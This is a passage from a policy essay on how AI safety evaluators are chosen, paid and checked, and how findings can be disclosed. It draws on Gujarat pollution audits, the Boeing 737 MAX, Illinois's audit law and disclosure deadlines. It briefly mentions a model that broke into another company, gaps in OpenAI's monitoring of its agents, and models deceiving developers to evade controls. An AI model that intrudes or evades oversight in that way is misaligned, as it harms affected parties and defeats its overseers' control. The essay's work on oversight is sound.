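Polls find little trust in either AI companies or the government, though the answers depend heavily on the question. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an August 2024 survey of more than 5,000 American adults. Of these, 59 percent had "not too much" or no confidence "at all" in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had as little confidence in the US government's ability to regulate it effectively. AI experts were only a little more confident, with 55 and 53 percent giving those answers.

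In surveys by Bentley University and Gallup, the share of Americans who trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly rose from 21 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025. "Businesses" includes companies such as banks and supermarkets that use chatbots, so the rise may have nothing to do with frontier developers.

In another 2025 Pew survey, 44 percent of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent didn't. With a Republican in the White House, 54 percent of Republicans trusted it to do so, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. A government's endorsement of an AI company may therefore persuade mainly the people who voted for that government, however good the government's tests are.

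All of these surveys were taken before the break-ins of summer 2026. A newer one, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), found that 64 percent of American adults thought so, while 8 percent thought development was too slow. Rodriguez also puts the share at two thirds and notes that it crosses party lines. Amodei and Altman could cite this as agreement with their warnings, although someone can think AI is moving too fast because they don't trust the people building it.

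Confidence that a company will act responsibly is different from belief in what it announces. Someone who thinks OpenAI is reckless might, for that reason, believe it when it admits that a model broke into another company. Similarly, confidence that the government can regulate AI doesn't show whether people would believe an agency that called a model safe. To measure belief in announcements, a pollster would have to show people an actual announcement and vary who made it.

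No published experiment appears to have done this for a government endorsement of a frontier developer's safety claim. In the closest work, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people and found that a certification label made them more willing to trust and use AI in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations. The study compared AI with and without a label, so it can't show whether people would trust the label less if they knew the developer had chosen and paid the auditor.

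## Whether ties between checker and checked distort results, and which remedies work

An experiment with factories in India suggests that people should trust a safety label less when the company behind the product has chosen and paid the auditor, at least if nobody checks the auditor's work.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state had required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and sent the regulator a report. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

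The system already had safeguards that people now suggest for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off anyone who filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could stay with the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

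The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have these audits. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges came back unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
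- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also re-measured a sample of plants that were still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly passed 29 percent of readings. The new rules cut these false passes by about 80 percent.

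Those figures allow a rough estimate of how often an auditor's pass was correct, assuming auditors never failed a reading that met the limit. Under the old rules, about 56 of every 100 readings actually met the limit and auditors passed about 85, so about two thirds of passes were correct. Under the new rules, about 62 met the limit and auditors passed 67, so more than nine in ten passes were correct.

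Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the false reports can't simply have come from a few bad firms.

Pollution also fell at the plants under the new rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread around their average). The drop came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit, so an honest report put those plants at the greatest risk. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the drop shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

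### How much payment and re-checking each contributed

The experiment can't show which reforms had an effect, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues do offer some weaker evidence about individual reforms.

When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, the pollution they reported at plants under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reported pollution at the other plants stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, though something else could have changed at the same time. It is also evidence for re-checks, since paying for accuracy requires them.

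More tentative evidence suggests that re-checks alone help, even when the company pays the auditor. Audit firms that had recently had a client re-checked became more accurate at plants under the old rules, where they still depended on the plant for their fees. If so, re-checks would be useful for AI, because the White House accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor.

Higher pay alone would probably have done little. Duflo and colleagues expect that unmonitored auditors would have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plant.

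An example with invented numbers shows why changing payment and re-checking together helps. Suppose an evaluator makes $2 million a year in profit from each of five AI developers and expects to keep them all for four more years. If it honestly reports that one developer's model is dangerous, that developer drops it, and the evaluator loses $8 million. If it calls the model safe and somebody exposes the lie, it loses all five clients, or $40 million. Lying is profitable if the chance of exposure is below 20 percent.

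An evaluator with only one client loses the same $8 million whether it reports honestly or is caught lying, so even certain exposure gives it no financial reason to be honest. If a public body assigns the work instead, an honest report costs the evaluator nothing, and a small chance of exposure is enough to deter lying.

Pollution is easier to re-check than AI safety. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions ten days after another engineer did and expect a similar number. A second evaluator could repeat a hacking test in much the same way, given the same version of the model with the same safeguards. But a judgment that those safeguards are good enough is much harder to re-check, because two competent evaluators could honestly disagree.

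Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and few people are qualified to test them, so a random draw would often pick someone who knows the company well. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors should keep an assignment for more than a year where such learning takes a lot of effort.

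### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor sent false readings to flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but it can delegate the work to a manufacturer's employees, who then act as its representatives. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the plane. About 1,500 Boeing employees represented the FAA, and an office of about 45 FAA staff, only 24 of them engineers, oversaw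 them.

Delegation alone does not explain the crashes well. The FAA had used it for more than 50 years, other countries use it too, and American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. But the FAA had recently changed how it delegated. It used to appoint individual engineers as its representatives, and they regularly dealt with a contact at the agency. Under a system that the FAA fully introduced in 2009, Boeing appointed and managed the representatives, and they dealt with the FAA's experts through Boeing managers. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

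Boeing's representatives noticed some of the problems. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the plane, one of them asked about MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments but decided that the software broke no real requirement. Several representatives also knew that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had found the result "catastrophic". None of this reached the FAA, because no rule required the representatives to report it.

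Other information was missing because Boeing wanted to avoid scrutiny. In 2013 a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system. Boeing staff had worried that calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training.

Representatives were also under pressure. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39 percent of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, for example over lightning protection on the 787.

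The House committee calls this regulatory capture, but that conclusion comes from one party's staff. A panel set up by the Transportation Department was less critical, reporting that experts didn't think a completely new certification would have made the plane safer. The staffing and delegation figures come from an inspector general and a technical review that the FAA commissioned, so they don't depend on the committee's politics. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Boeing's concealment is good evidence of industry action. It is less clear that Boeing caused the FAA to delegate so much, because the agency was also short of staff.

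An AI evaluator could end up in the same position as Boeing's representatives. If it is allowed to report dangers only to the developer, it can do excellent work and the public and the government may still learn nothing. It needs the right to contact a regulator directly, and a duty to report serious doubts even if the developer hasn't broken a rule.

### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

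Congress tried a different remedy for nuclear power by breaking up the agency in charge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had required the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. These aims conflicted in the early 1970s, when the commission held long hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to flood a reactor that is losing its normal coolant. Some of the commission's researchers testified that they doubted the calculations behind its safety standards. Agreeing with them would have slowed the industry the commission was supposed to encourage.

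In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. From January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected reactors, while a separate agency took over energy research and promotion. Much of the new regulator's staff came from the old commission.

Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulator. In 1977, a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had misread what was happening, much as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. Neither the reactor's manufacturer nor the regulator had clearly warned other plants about it.

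Splitting the agency removed a conflict from the law but didn't immediately change how people worked. The FAA's history suggests the same. Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the FAA's mission in 1996, two decades before the agency approved the 737 MAX. A separate regulator can also become too quick to warn, because people will blame it for an accident but not credit it for cheap electricity.

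CAISI combines similar roles to a lesser degree, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which exists partly to help American business. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that CAISI's remit moved towards standards and innovation in 2025, and expects this to interfere with any duty to collect safety reports. Moving the testers to a body with no duty to promote AI would give them one less reason to please developers, but they would still need a legal right to test the models.

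### Nursing-home inspectors and the revolving door

Some evidence suggests that personal ties to an industry matter less than critics think. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, studied Australian nursing-home inspectors and found three distinct forms of capture. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathised with the trouble homes had in meeting the standards, and some weren't tough.

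Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. Those who hoped for a job in the industry were more likely to identify or sympathise with it. But neither their attitudes nor their careers explained much about how toughly they enforced the rules. Makkai and Braithwaite conclude that capture depends on the situation an inspector is in, and that it is a mistake to restrict movement between the industry and the regulator.

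This fits what happened in Gujarat, where the same firms behaved differently under different rules. It also means that an evaluator's former employers are weak evidence about its next report. But a nursing home inspector works for the government and doesn't need the owner's goodwill to enter the building. AI evaluators often need the developer's goodwill, so their sympathies may affect their work more.

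Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. If their replacements are less tough than they were, the agency will gradually become more lenient even if no individual inspector changes. A study that compares only the people who stayed would miss this.

Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, a larger and more recent study, points the other way. It covers the careers of 1.9 million people who had held top positions in about 373,000 American firms. One in three public firms employed a former regulator, and firms more prone to cheating were fined less often after hiring one. The former regulators may have won these firms lenient treatment or taught them to obey the rules. The study looked at fines, whereas the clearest links in the Australian study were with attitudes.

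The prospect of a job can influence an official even if nobody offers one. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a bribe requires an agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. An official who hopes for a job only has to notice whom the firms have hired before. De Chiara and Schwarz think closing the revolving door can solve the problem of capture but warn that it can create other inefficiencies.

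A narrower rule for AI could bar evaluators from testing any company they hope to join, and from joining a company within a year or two of testing it. This would address the career ambitions that mattered in the Australian study, while still letting testing organizations hire former employees of frontier developers.

### METR's independence

METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Amodei wanted evaluators like it to have "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops". Sacks disputed METR's independence and, according to Erickson's Townhall column, called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

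This charge covers several kinds of tie, some more worrying than others. Erickson traces money from Anthropic's investors to campaigners but doesn't identify any payment to METR. METR has said it relies on donations and doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although the companies have given it free model access and computing credits. If so, it avoids the main problem in Gujarat, where auditors who reported bad news could lose their fees.

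METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and METR began as a project at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded before he joined CAISI. These personal ties make what Kwak calls cultural capture plausible. Such capture could bias METR towards accepting Anthropic's warnings as well as its reassurances, and Sacks doesn't say which he expects.

A greater concern is that METR, like the government testers, has no legal right to access frontier models. Embedding its staff in a developer's offices would let them examine much more, but METR would also lose more if the developer withdrew that access.

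In October METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents, which shows that it will criticise a company that gives it access. Someone who shares Sacks's suspicion could fairly reply that OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, and that an equally critical report on Anthropic would be more convincing. A second evaluator with no links to Anthropic's investors could also check METR's work directly by repeating a random sample of its tests on Anthropic's models. If the results matched, METR's friendships would matter much less.

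### Ways to choose and pay an evaluator

Evaluators' independence depends on separate decisions about who chooses them, who pays them, what they can see and whom they can tell, though much of the argument over evaluators treats it as one property.

A company that hires its own evaluator can start quickly and is likely to cooperate, but this arrangement failed in Gujarat. A long record of honest reports could give evaluators a reason to resist pressure from the company, since customers may give more weight to an evaluator with a good reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in markets with few auditors, but add that even very concentrated American markets haven't reliably produced honest reports without oversight.

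Embedding evaluators in the company's offices mainly improves access. Mehta proposes a measure that multiplies the hours an evaluator spends testing by a score for independence, between 0 and 1, and a score for access. Access to everything inside the model scores 1.0, permission to retrain it scores 0.7, and use of the public interface scores 0.2.

If a completely independent evaluator spends 1,000 hours on the public interface, that counts as 200 hours (1,000 × 1 for independence × 0.2 for access). An embedded evaluator with full access and an independence score of 0.5 (an invented figure) would reach the same total in 400 hours. This reflects a real trade-off, because a less independent evaluator may still find far more from the inside.

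But the formula also lets a developer make up for an evaluator's lack of independence with more hours of testing. An evaluator with an independence score of 0.1 and full access would be credited with 200 hours after 2,000 hours of work. If that evaluator always agrees with the developer, its verdict is worthless however long it works. A minimum independence score would help. Mehta describes the access scores as placeholders and warns that a heavily tested model isn't always safer.

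Under a licensing system, the government decides who may act as an evaluator. Mehta summarises a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, in which licensed private regulators would compete to oversee AI developers. The government would audit these regulators and set the results they had to achieve. Competition might produce better methods, but developers could also choose the most lenient regulator. Gujarat's auditors were also certified, and the threat of losing their certificates did little to keep them honest.

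If a public body assigns the evaluator, the developer can't look for a favorable one. But politicians may influence the body instead, as they did when the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews. The body could reduce this risk by drawing evaluators at random from a published list and letting them publish without its approval.

A compulsory levy on all developers does roughly what the central pool did in Gujarat. It needn't be large, since 0.1 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue alone would have raised $16.8 million, more than CAISI's budget of about $15 million for the whole year. A levy that grows with revenue also avoids the burden on small developers that Sacks and Erickson complain about. But it gives the body that spends the money a reason to want the industry to grow, so the legislature should set the rate and the body's budget separately.

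| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired by the company | The developer | The developer | Quick to arrange | Honest bad news can cost the evaluator its client |
| Embedded in the company's offices | The developer, unless the law says otherwise | The developer, donors or the government | Sees unreleased models and daily work | May adopt the staff's outlook or need permission to speak |
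| Licensed | The developer, from an approved list | Usually the developer | The government can remove bad evaluators | Developers can pick the most lenient |
| Assigned by a public body | The public body | The developer at a fixed fee, or the public | Developers can't shop around | Politicians can put pressure on the body |
| Paid from a levy | Whoever the law names | All developers | The evaluator's fee doesn't depend on its client | Does little if the developer still chooses |

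These arrangements can be combined. The closest match to what worked in Gujarat would be a public body that assigns evaluators, pays them from a levy and has someone else repeat part of their work. The evaluators could still have desks at the company, which would give them the access Amodei offered without letting Anthropic choose them.

### The Illinois audit law

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California and New York require developers only to describe how they use outside evaluators, not to undergo an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

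Law firms' summaries give these main terms:

- From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later, a developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audit covers the developer's compliance with the law and the internal controls meant to ensure it.
- The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.
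- The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow generally accepted auditing standards.
- The developer must hand over everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, though it can impose security and confidentiality rules. Wilson Sonsini adds that the report must address whether the developer "substantially complied".
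- The developer must keep each unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, and for five years after that.

These terms are stronger than the White House accord's because they are law and the auditor has a right to see the evidence. The rule on fees forbids a company from promising a bonus for a good report, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to write one. Anthropic's draft federal bill had a similar rule and the same weakness.

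As under the accord, the audit is only as demanding as the developer's own commitments. The law requires each large developer to write and publish a safety framework covering subjects such as catastrophic risk and cybersecurity, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions requirements to publish audit results, so outsiders will at least learn something about how well developers follow their frameworks.

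DLA Piper (2026) points out that nobody in the Illinois state government has an explicit right to read the unredacted reports. This is the biggest difference from Gujarat, where reports went to a regulator that could shut a plant down. It also makes re-checking harder, because officials can't easily compare an auditor's full findings with someone else's. Illinois could fix this by giving a state agency access to the full reports and money to repeat some of the work, without changing who pays the auditors.

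Federal lawmakers are also considering audits, in a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants audits to be compulsory for all frontier developers. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, argues in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do.

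AVERI has also proposed grading audits by how much assurance they provide. The lowest of its four levels resembles the limited outside testing that developers already allow, while the highest would be rigorous enough to support an international treaty. This would stop a company from calling a brief review of its paperwork an "audit". The scale would also need to account for who chose the auditor, because Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they were supposed to take detailed measurements on every visit.

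## How to keep both the developer and the public informed

An honest, well-paid evaluator can't help the public much if secrecy rules forbid it to say what it found. The encryption findings of December 2026 raised this problem. Publishing the weaknesses in detail might have helped criminals, but hospitals, banks and bitcoin owners had to decide what to do about their own systems. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* relays Axios's description of the problem as how to warn people without causing a panic or helping those who want to misuse AI.

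The state has to inform the developer, and both have to inform the public. If intelligence officers see foreign hackers trying to steal a model, the developer needs to hear in time to stop them. If a classified test exposes a flaw, the developer's engineers need enough detail to fix it. And if officials ask for a pause in a line of research, as the NSA reportedly did with cryptography, the developer needs to know why, or it can't tell whether a narrower pause would be enough.

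The public can manage with less detail, but it needs to know:

- what the claim is, and how confident the speakers are;
- what they are withholding, and why;
- who has checked the claim, and whether the checkers did their own work;
- whether ordinary people or organisations should do anything;
- when the next statement will come, even if nothing has changed by then.

Eurasia Review proposes short, dated assessments, modeled on the updates about asteroid 2024 YR4. On 18 February 2025, the European Space Agency put the chance of an impact in 2032 at 2.8 percent. A week later, after more observations, it lowered the estimate to 0.001 percent, and anyone who had followed the updates could see why it had changed.

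The US agencies' joint statement of 2 December does badly on this list. It didn't say which systems were affected, and The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that it gave no specific timelines or technical requirements. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, posted one statement late on 3 December. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) found that the NIST statement named no algorithms and that NIST hadn't linked to it from its home page or news pages.

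Keeping the developer informed can also conflict with keeping the public informed. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know about the findings are sworn to secrecy, and would risk losing access to the biggest event of their careers if they spoke. Similarly, a developer can't publicly share the secrets it learns from the state, so an arrangement that keeps developers well informed may leave everyone else worse off.

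### Publishing the terms of testing

The easiest reform is to publish the agreements under which government bodies test models. Readers could then see whether testers get a model with its safeguards removed, how long they have to test it, and whether the company or the White House can stop them from publishing. The developer would also learn which other agencies will see its results and what they may do with them. In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend two models and gave it ninety minutes to comply. With a published agreement, Anthropic might at least have known when a test result could lead to a suspension.

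Readers can't tell from an agreement how any model performed in testing. The government could also publish a register of the models it has tested and the date it finished testing each one, which would give a foreign spy very little useful information.

The danger is that the parties agree on an easy test and then advertise it. A company could truthfully say that the government had tested its model when the testers had looked only at chemistry. Publishing the terms lets critics point this out, as long as the parties have no separate private agreement.

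### A secret report with a certified summary

When results have to stay classified, an agency can write a full report for people with clearances and a summary for everyone else. An outside body then reads both and certifies that the summary accurately reflects the report. This gives the developer's cleared staff the detail they need to fix problems while still telling the public the conclusion.

Under a 1980 law on classified evidence, prosecutors in American criminal courts may give a defendant a summary in place of a secret document, but only if the judge finds that the summary gives the defendant substantially the same ability to mount a defence as the document would. A similar test for safety announcements would require that people who read only the summary take the same precautions as they would after reading the whole report.

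That test requires more than literal truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classified report estimates that breaking one common key costs $200 million today and will cost $2 million in three years. The summary "no immediate and widespread threat" would be accurate, but a bank would plan very differently if it knew the second figure. A certifier should refuse to sign that summary and be free to announce the refusal.

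Public summaries can misrepresent the original when nobody outside checks them. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and published a white paper on the same subject. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the white paper had dropped caveats such as "we judge", and so misrepresented how sure the agencies were.

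Certification can show that a public summary matches the secret report, but not that the report is correct. An agency that wants to hide something can also write the secret report vaguely, so that a vague summary matches it. The certifier therefore needs to be able to question the people who did the work.

### A standing panel of cleared experts

A panel of experts with security clearances could judge whether the report is right. The Cryptography Incident Review Group did this for Anthropic's lattice papers, but those were about to become public anyway. No rule entitles the group to see secret findings. Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'* repeats CyberScoop's observation that the group's website didn't explain how it would choose cases, how it would publish its findings or whether it had any formal authority. A standing panel would have to settle these questions before its first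 case.

It would also need rules about financial conflicts of interest. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that one member of the review group is a research partner at the venture capital firm a16z and another is chief scientific officer at Algorand, a cryptocurrency company. Good cryptographers with no such ties would be hard to find. But a panel member who learned in secret that elliptic curves were weak could make a fortune by betting against bitcoin, so members should have to declare their holdings and stop trading in anything their work could affect.

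Britain has tried something close to this. From 2010 the Chinese company Huawei paid for a centre in Oxfordshire where staff with British security clearances examined its telecoms equipment. An oversight board, later chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, published a yearly report, and outside auditors checked that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that the risks to national security were under control. The public learned of this unwelcome finding without the board publishing a list of flaws that attackers could exploit. Officials had less reason to avoid criticising a Chinese supplier than a domestic one, though they had also let Huawei into British networks and had that decision to defend.

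Because the public would have to take a panel's reasoning on trust, the members' terms should let them publish an unclassified verdict, report how many members disagreed, and announce that the government has blocked a statement. Without that last right, the public could not tell whether the panel was silent because it had found nothing or because officials had stopped it from speaking.

Such a panel is vulnerable to whoever appoints its members and grants their clearances. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose cleared members review American surveillance programmes, lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump removed its three Democratic members. If several bodies appointed the members, including some outside the executive branch, the panel would be harder to disable quickly.

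### Disclosure deadlines

People who find flaws in software have long argued with the companies that have to fix them, and they have settled much of that argument by setting deadlines. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details so that users can install the fix. It allows 14 extra days when a fix is nearly ready, but gives the maker only 7 days instead of 90 when attackers are already using the flaw.

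In July 2025 the team added a step that would suit AI developers well. About a week after reporting a flaw, it announces which product is affected, when it sent the report and when the deadline expires. This tells the public that a flaw exists and how long its details will stay secret, without revealing how to exploit it.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave no such date in December. They had a fair reason not to promise full publication in 90 days, because replacing a cipher worldwide takes years, whereas a company can replace faulty code in weeks. Britain's target is 2031 for its most important services and 2035 for everything else. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that British officials still thought this timetable sufficient after hearing of the discovery.

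The solution is to set different deadlines for different facts. The names of the affected systems could be published immediately or within weeks, the dates of discovery within 90 days, and the method only after most users had moved off those systems or someone else had found it. A party that wanted an extension would have to give written reasons to someone with the power to refuse. Otherwise extensions become routine, which is how deadlines usually fail when the government and the company both prefer not to disclose. A deadline also helps a developer that wants to disclose, since it doesn't need permission once the deadline has passed.

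The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a product's maker about flaws that its agencies find or buy. Under the charter, which the White House published in 2017, an agency submits a newly discovered flaw to a secretariat, and the other agencies have five business days to say whether they have an interest in it. A board drawn from intelligence, defence and civilian departments then weighs the flaw's value for spying against the danger to everyone who uses the product. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision each year.

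The government tells a company about a flaw only if the board decides in favour of disclosure, and it tells the public even less. According to the first public figures, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including 10 it had withheld in earlier years. The figures didn't include the number it was still withholding, so outsiders can't work out how often the board chooses secrecy.

The NSA, which has more to lose from disclosure than most agencies, runs the secretariat. Under the charter, the NSA is also the first to receive flaws found in any cryptography it has approved. The labs' joint statement doesn't mention this process, which was designed for flaws that agencies hold rather than discoveries that companies bring to them. A version for AI findings would need to let the developer argue its case before the board, house the secretariat outside the NSA, and publish the number of findings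 withheld.

### Reports to legislators and inspectors general

American law requires the executive branch to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Legislators could ask for the same with AI findings, so that they don't have to request a briefing based on rumours, as two representatives did on 30 November. Agencies also have inspectors general, internal watchdogs who can examine classified records. An inspector general could use those records to check whether the labs reported their findings "promptly".

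If officials had to put every request to pause research or withhold a result in writing, with reasons and an end date, and send a copy to the inspector general and the committees, a developer that felt bullied could complain to those bodies instead of having to stay silent or sue.

Ordinary people would mainly learn that someone outside the agency had looked into the matter. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He couldn't reveal the interpretation, and the public learned of it two years later from Edward Snowden. A modest improvement would be to let developers publish, in broad bands, how many requests to keep quiet they receive, as companies have been able to do since 2014 for secret national security demands for data.

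Committees rely on the agencies for their facts, which makes them vulnerable to the information capture that Bagley's work describes. Inspectors general keep their jobs only as long as the president tolerates them, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

All these arrangements depend on someone outside the company knowing there is something to ask about, which incident laws are meant to ensure. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

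These laws probably would not have required disclosure of the encryption findings. Under SB 53, the theft of a model or a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a model that deceives its developer to evade its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Finding a weakness in a cipher during an authorised test fits none of these categories. The obvious amendment is to add dangerous discoveries to the list, but legislators would have to define them, and companies would have a strong incentive to lobby for a narrow definition.

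The reports are confidential. From 2027, the California office is to publish an anonymised yearly summary, so the public will learn roughly how many incidents there were but not which companies had them. Developers get little in return unless the office tells them what it has learned from other companies' accidents. Aviation regulators do this routinely, and AI developers would benefit from it at least as much.

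Two less noticed parts of SB 53 bear more directly on safety announcements. The law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. And when a developer redacts part of a document the law requires, it must keep the original for five years and describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. If the redaction rule had applied to the joint statement, the labs would have had to explain why they were withholding the dates.

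Whistleblowers can reveal a finding that the company never reported. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it about how the company is handling their complaint. The law doesn't give the same protection to someone who goes to a newspaper, and it may not cover a researcher outside the safety teams.

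State law also can't authorise anyone to reveal classified information. Employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it looks credible. The head of the agency then has 7 days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine that the inspector general had found credible, and the committees got it only after a public dispute. An employee of a lab that shared its findings voluntarily might not be eligible to use this process.

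### Giving public-interest groups the regulator's information

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more ambitious remedy they called tripartism, which adds a public-interest group as a third party to the dealings between regulator and firm. The group would get all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the two, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

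The aim is to make capture harder. To use invented numbers, if an industry can win over the agency in 30 percent of cases and the group in 20 percent, and these are independent, it wins over both in only 6 percent. Ayres and Braithwaite knew that groups could be captured too, so they wanted the seat to be contestable, meaning that a rival group could take it from one that had grown too friendly with the firm.

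Money from early investors in Anthropic has reached some of the campaigners who warn about AI, so their independence is doubtful. If one of their groups held the seat, Sacks would call it a second seat for Anthropic. Rotating the seat among organisations with different fears would be better. An association of hospitals or small software companies would have reason to challenge both false alarms and false reassurances, because its members have to pay for unnecessary precautions and suffer when necessary ones are missing.

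Secrecy is the harder problem. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the group's ordinary members to see the information, but no government will show a working attack on encryption to all of them. The group could instead send a delegate with a security clearance. Since 2015, the secret court that approves American intelligence surveillance has been able to call on cleared outside lawyers to argue for privacy and civil liberties. But members would find it difficult to judge or replace a delegate who can't tell them anything, which removes much of the protection against capture. At the least, the delegate should be able to tell them whether the public summary left out anything they would have wanted to know.

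### Sealed commitments

A developer that can't publish a finding can still put on record what it knew and when. It writes a document and runs it through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. It then publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly calculate the text from the string or find a different text that produces the same string. When the developer releases the document, anyone can hash it and check whether the result matches the published string.

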